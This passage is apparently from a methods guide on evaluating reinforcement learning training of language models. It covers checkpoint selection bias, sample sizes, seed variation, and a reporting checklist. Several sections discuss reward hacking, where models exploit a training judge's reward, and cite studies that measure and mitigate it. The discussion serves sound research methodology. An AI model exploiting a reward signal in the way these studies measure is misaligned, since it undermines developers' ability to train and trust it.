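| Checkpoints compared | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Expected excess, in points |
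|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

In practice the excess is usually smaller. Neighboring checkpoints are tested on the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess for ten checkpoints drops from 3.1 to 2.2 points. The excess also shrinks if one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, because that checkpoint would probably be selected anyway.

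Training more seeds doesn't remove the excess. If a researcher picks the best of ten checkpoints in each of five runs, each run's score is about 3 points too high on average, and so is their mean. A comparison between methods becomes unfair when one method's score is picked from more checkpoints. If a new method were reported at the best of 20 checkpoints and an equally good baseline at its final checkpoint, the new method would appear almost 4 points better.

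Giving both methods the same number of checkpoints doesn't always make a comparison fair. The spacecraft paper compared a policy trained inside the world model with one trained in the simulator itself, using the best of 20 checkpoints for each, chosen by average score over 100 flights. The chosen checkpoints scored 217 and 193, a 24-point lead for the world model. On 100 new flights they scored 190 and 184, a difference well within the noise, and the paper now reports a tie instead of its original win. Selection had inflated the world-model policy's score by 28 points and the other's by 9. The world-model policy had more disastrous flights, which makes its average noisier and may explain why it gained more from selection.

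One checkpoint of Verma's search agent also scored lower on a larger test. On about 36 questions per dataset, it scored 66.7% on trivia questions and 41.7% on real search queries. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The 11-point drop on trivia is about 1.4 standard errors of the smaller test. Picking the best of eight equally good checkpoints would inflate the score by about that much on average. The training recipe that scored best on the small tests also scored best on the larger ones.

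### More questions and more seeds

The margins below show why the smaller test was inadequate. The first column of margins is from Verma and applies to a single score near 50%. The margins in the second are √2 times as large and apply to the difference between two scores with independent errors.

| Questions | 95% margin for one score | 95% margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points | ±23.1 points |
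| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |

Verma recommends 1,000 questions for publishing small differences but suggests that 500 are enough to detect a gap of 5 points. The last column shows that 500 are enough only if the correlation between the two checkpoints' errors is about 0.35 or higher. It often is when both checkpoints answer the same questions, and a researcher can check by counting the questions that only one of them gets right.

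Even large evaluations can give different results for the same search agent, which averaged 30.8% in one and 23.1% in another, both with 500 questions per dataset. Verma hasn't resolved the discrepancy but lists possible causes, such as a different method of extracting answers or a different description of the search tool. Every method in a comparison should therefore be run through the same evaluation software, including baselines with published scores.

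Testing on more questions doesn't reduce the error from variation between seeds. Suppose true accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a researcher trains three seeds and tests them on the same 500 questions. The seeds contribute about 1.7 points to the standard error of the method's average accuracy and the questions contribute up to 2.2, for a combined standard error of up to about 2.8. Using 5,000 questions would only lower that to about 1.9. Getting much below 1.9 requires training more seeds.

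This takes a lot of compute, and Verma accepts single-seed results for quantities such as generation speed, where one run provides many measurements. A two-point gain in accuracy needs more than one seed, because the difference between seeds can easily be that large. The guide retracts its earlier claim that a compressed model was as good as the original, because that claim was based on a single seed.

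### Failed runs that disappear from the average

The table shows five invented runs of one method with different seeds.

| Seed | Best checkpoint | Accuracy there | Accuracy at the final step, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 400 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Step 700 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Step 300 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Step 500 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 5 | Step 200 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

At each seed's best checkpoint, the method's average score is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.02. At the final step, they are 0.34 and 0.22. The first pair of numbers alone would make the method look reliable, although two of the five runs collapsed.

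The higher average is the relevant one for a developer who has labelled questions and can stop each run at its peak. A developer without labels can't do this and should care more about the collapses, so reporting both averages is useful to both. The column of steps also shows that the best step ranges from 200 to 700, which means nobody could reuse one fixed stopping step for a sixth run.

Picking the best checkpoint also reduces the ordinary variation between seeds in runs that don't fail. The maximum of ten independent normal errors has a standard deviation 0.59 times that of a single error. If noise alone gives scores at a fixed step a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the best-of-ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Picking the best checkpoint therefore narrows the error bars and inflates the average, and both make a result look more convincing.

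Leaving out a failed seed has a stronger effect. For early checkpoints where some seeds failed, Bansal and colleagues report the favorable seed and say so. With the checkpoint from 4 billion tokens, accuracy on the first attempt rose from about 2% to about 18%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work that early in a model's development, but one good seed and one bad seed aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

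Experiments with few seeds can miss failures altogether. If one run in five fails, three seeds will all succeed about half the time, and ten seeds about 11% of the time. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten seeds for every experiment, and one of its main measures is the share of runs that ended in exploitation. This measure also counts runs in which the model's outputs broke down, so a method can't score well by ruining the model.

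### Reporting the chosen checkpoint and the final one

A researcher can also check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of checkpoint. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Budget Internalization*, where they trained models on mathematics problems with a fixed maximum output length. One 4-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens scored 35.9% on competition problems at that length, compared with 1.1% for the untrained model. When both could write up to 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 48.1% and the untrained one 78.3%. Training had made the model better at short answers but much less able to benefit from extra length.

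Zavidnyi and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation accuracy at the length limit used in training. This could have favored checkpoints that do well at short lengths and badly at long ones, so they also evaluated the final checkpoint of each run, from step 300. The 18 runs covered three models, with two length limits per model and three seeds for each combination. The chosen checkpoints came from steps 160 to 300. With either checkpoint, all 18 runs showed a gain at the training limit and a loss at much greater lengths, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

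Individual scores changed with the stopping point. One run scored 17.8% at its chosen step, 280, and 24.4% at step 300. The test had only 60 problems, with three answers to each, so much of this difference could be noise. Across the 18 runs, with up to 16,000 tokens per answer, the chosen checkpoints averaged 36.4% and the final ones 36.6%. Choosing by validation accuracy brought no visible benefit on the separate test, probably because these runs had no late collapse to avoid.

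The study also shows that a validation set with the same length limit as training can't reveal the loss at longer lengths, whichever checkpoint the researcher chooses. Whether the trained or the untrained model looks better depends only on the test length.

### Methods that tie at their peaks

Some methods matter mainly after the peak, so comparing best checkpoints can miss their effect. One example is Yang and colleagues' method, which drops random criteria from each rubric during training. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for their 8-billion-parameter model, as the best score up to step 600 and the average over steps 400 to 600. The last row is a rival method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the model's responses differ most.

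| Training method | Medicine: best score | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Reweighted criteria | 31.0 | 27.0 | – | – |

In medicine, the four methods' best scores are within 0.6 points of each other, so a reader who saw only those would conclude that the choice of method made no difference. In the late window, the scores are up to 3.1 points apart. In science, the advantage of dropping half of the criteria grows from 2.3 points to 7 points.

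Selection also inflates the best score, because it is the highest of about 30 evaluations. The window average avoids this by using the same steps for every method, and averaging 11 evaluations reduces noise. But the window measures how well a method maintains its performance when training continues too long. The best score, preferably measured again on new questions, is more useful to a developer who can stop at the peak.

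Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the 2-point difference in medicine could be due to the seed. Dropout's overall advantage is better supported, because across two dropout rates, three model sizes and two subjects, dropout had the higher window average in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

A stopping rule based on collapse can also give two methods different amounts of training. Wu and colleagues score their baseline at a checkpoint before it collapses at step 58, but they use step 205 for any method that finishes training. These scores fairly reflect what a user would get from each method. They don't show whether the surviving method learns more from the same amount of training, because it had more than three times as many steps. Scoring both methods at a step shortly before the baseline collapses would answer that question.

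Verma describes a comparison of four methods for stabilizing training in which the ranking depended on the measure. COMBO had the highest validation accuracy at step 40. GSPO reached the highest peak training reward within 100 steps, about 67% above that of a third method, while COMBO's peak was the lowest. COMBO had no validation results from later steps, so nobody could tell whether its early lead would have lasted. The guide advises choosing the measure and the number of steps before the runs begin, and relying more on held-out accuracy than on training reward. This advice is sensible because the reward of Verma's search agent also rose while the agent was getting worse.

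### Delaying exploitation or preventing it

A method that slows training will usually slow exploitation too. In the invented example below, both methods follow the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning. Method A's true quality peaks at step 400. Method B is the same method at half the speed, so it peaks at step 800. The table shows each method's gain in true quality at a given step, as a share of its peak gain.

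| Step | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 85% |
| 800 | 61% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 97% |
| 1,600 | Below zero | 61% |
| 2,000 | Below zero | 21% |

If the researcher ends all runs at step 1,000, B seems to have prevented the problem that ruined A. But at step 2,000, B is just as bad as A was at step 1,000, so B only delayed the problem. Comparing best checkpoints wouldn't show this delay either, because both methods have the same peak.

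Slower training still has some value because it leaves more time to notice a problem and makes the exact stopping step less important. But a developer can get the same benefit more simply by lowering the learning rate, so a new method should do better than that. The debate method of Kenton and colleagues also needs this comparison, because they trained it at a lower learning rate.

One test is to train for longer. Yang and colleagues extended two of their 8-billion-parameter runs in each subject, one with the full rubric and one with about half of it dropped, from roughly 1.3 passes over the training data to two. The runs with dropout stayed ahead throughout. This alone rules out only a short delay, because a method that halved the rate of decline could also stay ahead for that long.

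Another test compares the methods at the same stage of exploitation instead of the same step. If B is only slower, the two methods will have the same true quality whenever they exploit the reward equally. Yang and colleagues matched their extended runs by the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected. After the first pass over the data, the dropout run scored between 0.2 and 2.5 points higher at every matched point in medicine, and 1.6 points higher on average in science. This suggests that dropout does more than delay the same decline, although its scores also fell after the peak. Without a second judge to measure exploitation, researchers can match runs by KL distance, as in comparisons between model sizes.

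Wong and colleagues found that easier training problems made exploitation rarer and later, which raised the question of whether those problems only delayed it. They extended the runs on easy problems from 400 steps to 800 and saw only minor differences in exploitation and performance. This is fairly good evidence that easy problems weren't just delaying exploitation by a factor of up to about two. They didn't have the budget to extend their other runs, so the question remains open for the other methods they tested.

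If the baseline declines at step 500, stability at step 600 is very little evidence that a new method prevents the decline. The new method's run should continue at least until its model has moved as far from its starting point as the baseline model had when it declined. If the method keeps the model from ever moving that far, the researcher should also check that the model still learns enough to be useful.

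### A checklist for reporting

Someone who reports a result from a chosen checkpoint can avoid most of these problems by doing the following:

1. Write down the stopping rule before training, including the score it uses, the interval between checkpoints and the maximum number of steps. Use the same rule for every seed and every method.
2. Choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another. Give the number of questions in both sets.
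3. List the chosen step for each seed. Widely scattered steps mean that a fixed stopping step won't carry over to new runs.
4. Report the final checkpoint's score next to the chosen one's. If the two lead to different conclusions, say so with the main result.
5. Give the number of runs started and the number that collapsed, exploited the reward or failed to learn, and keep the failed runs in the averages.
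6. Publish the full curves of training reward and true quality for every seed, and continue the runs well past the point where the baseline declined.
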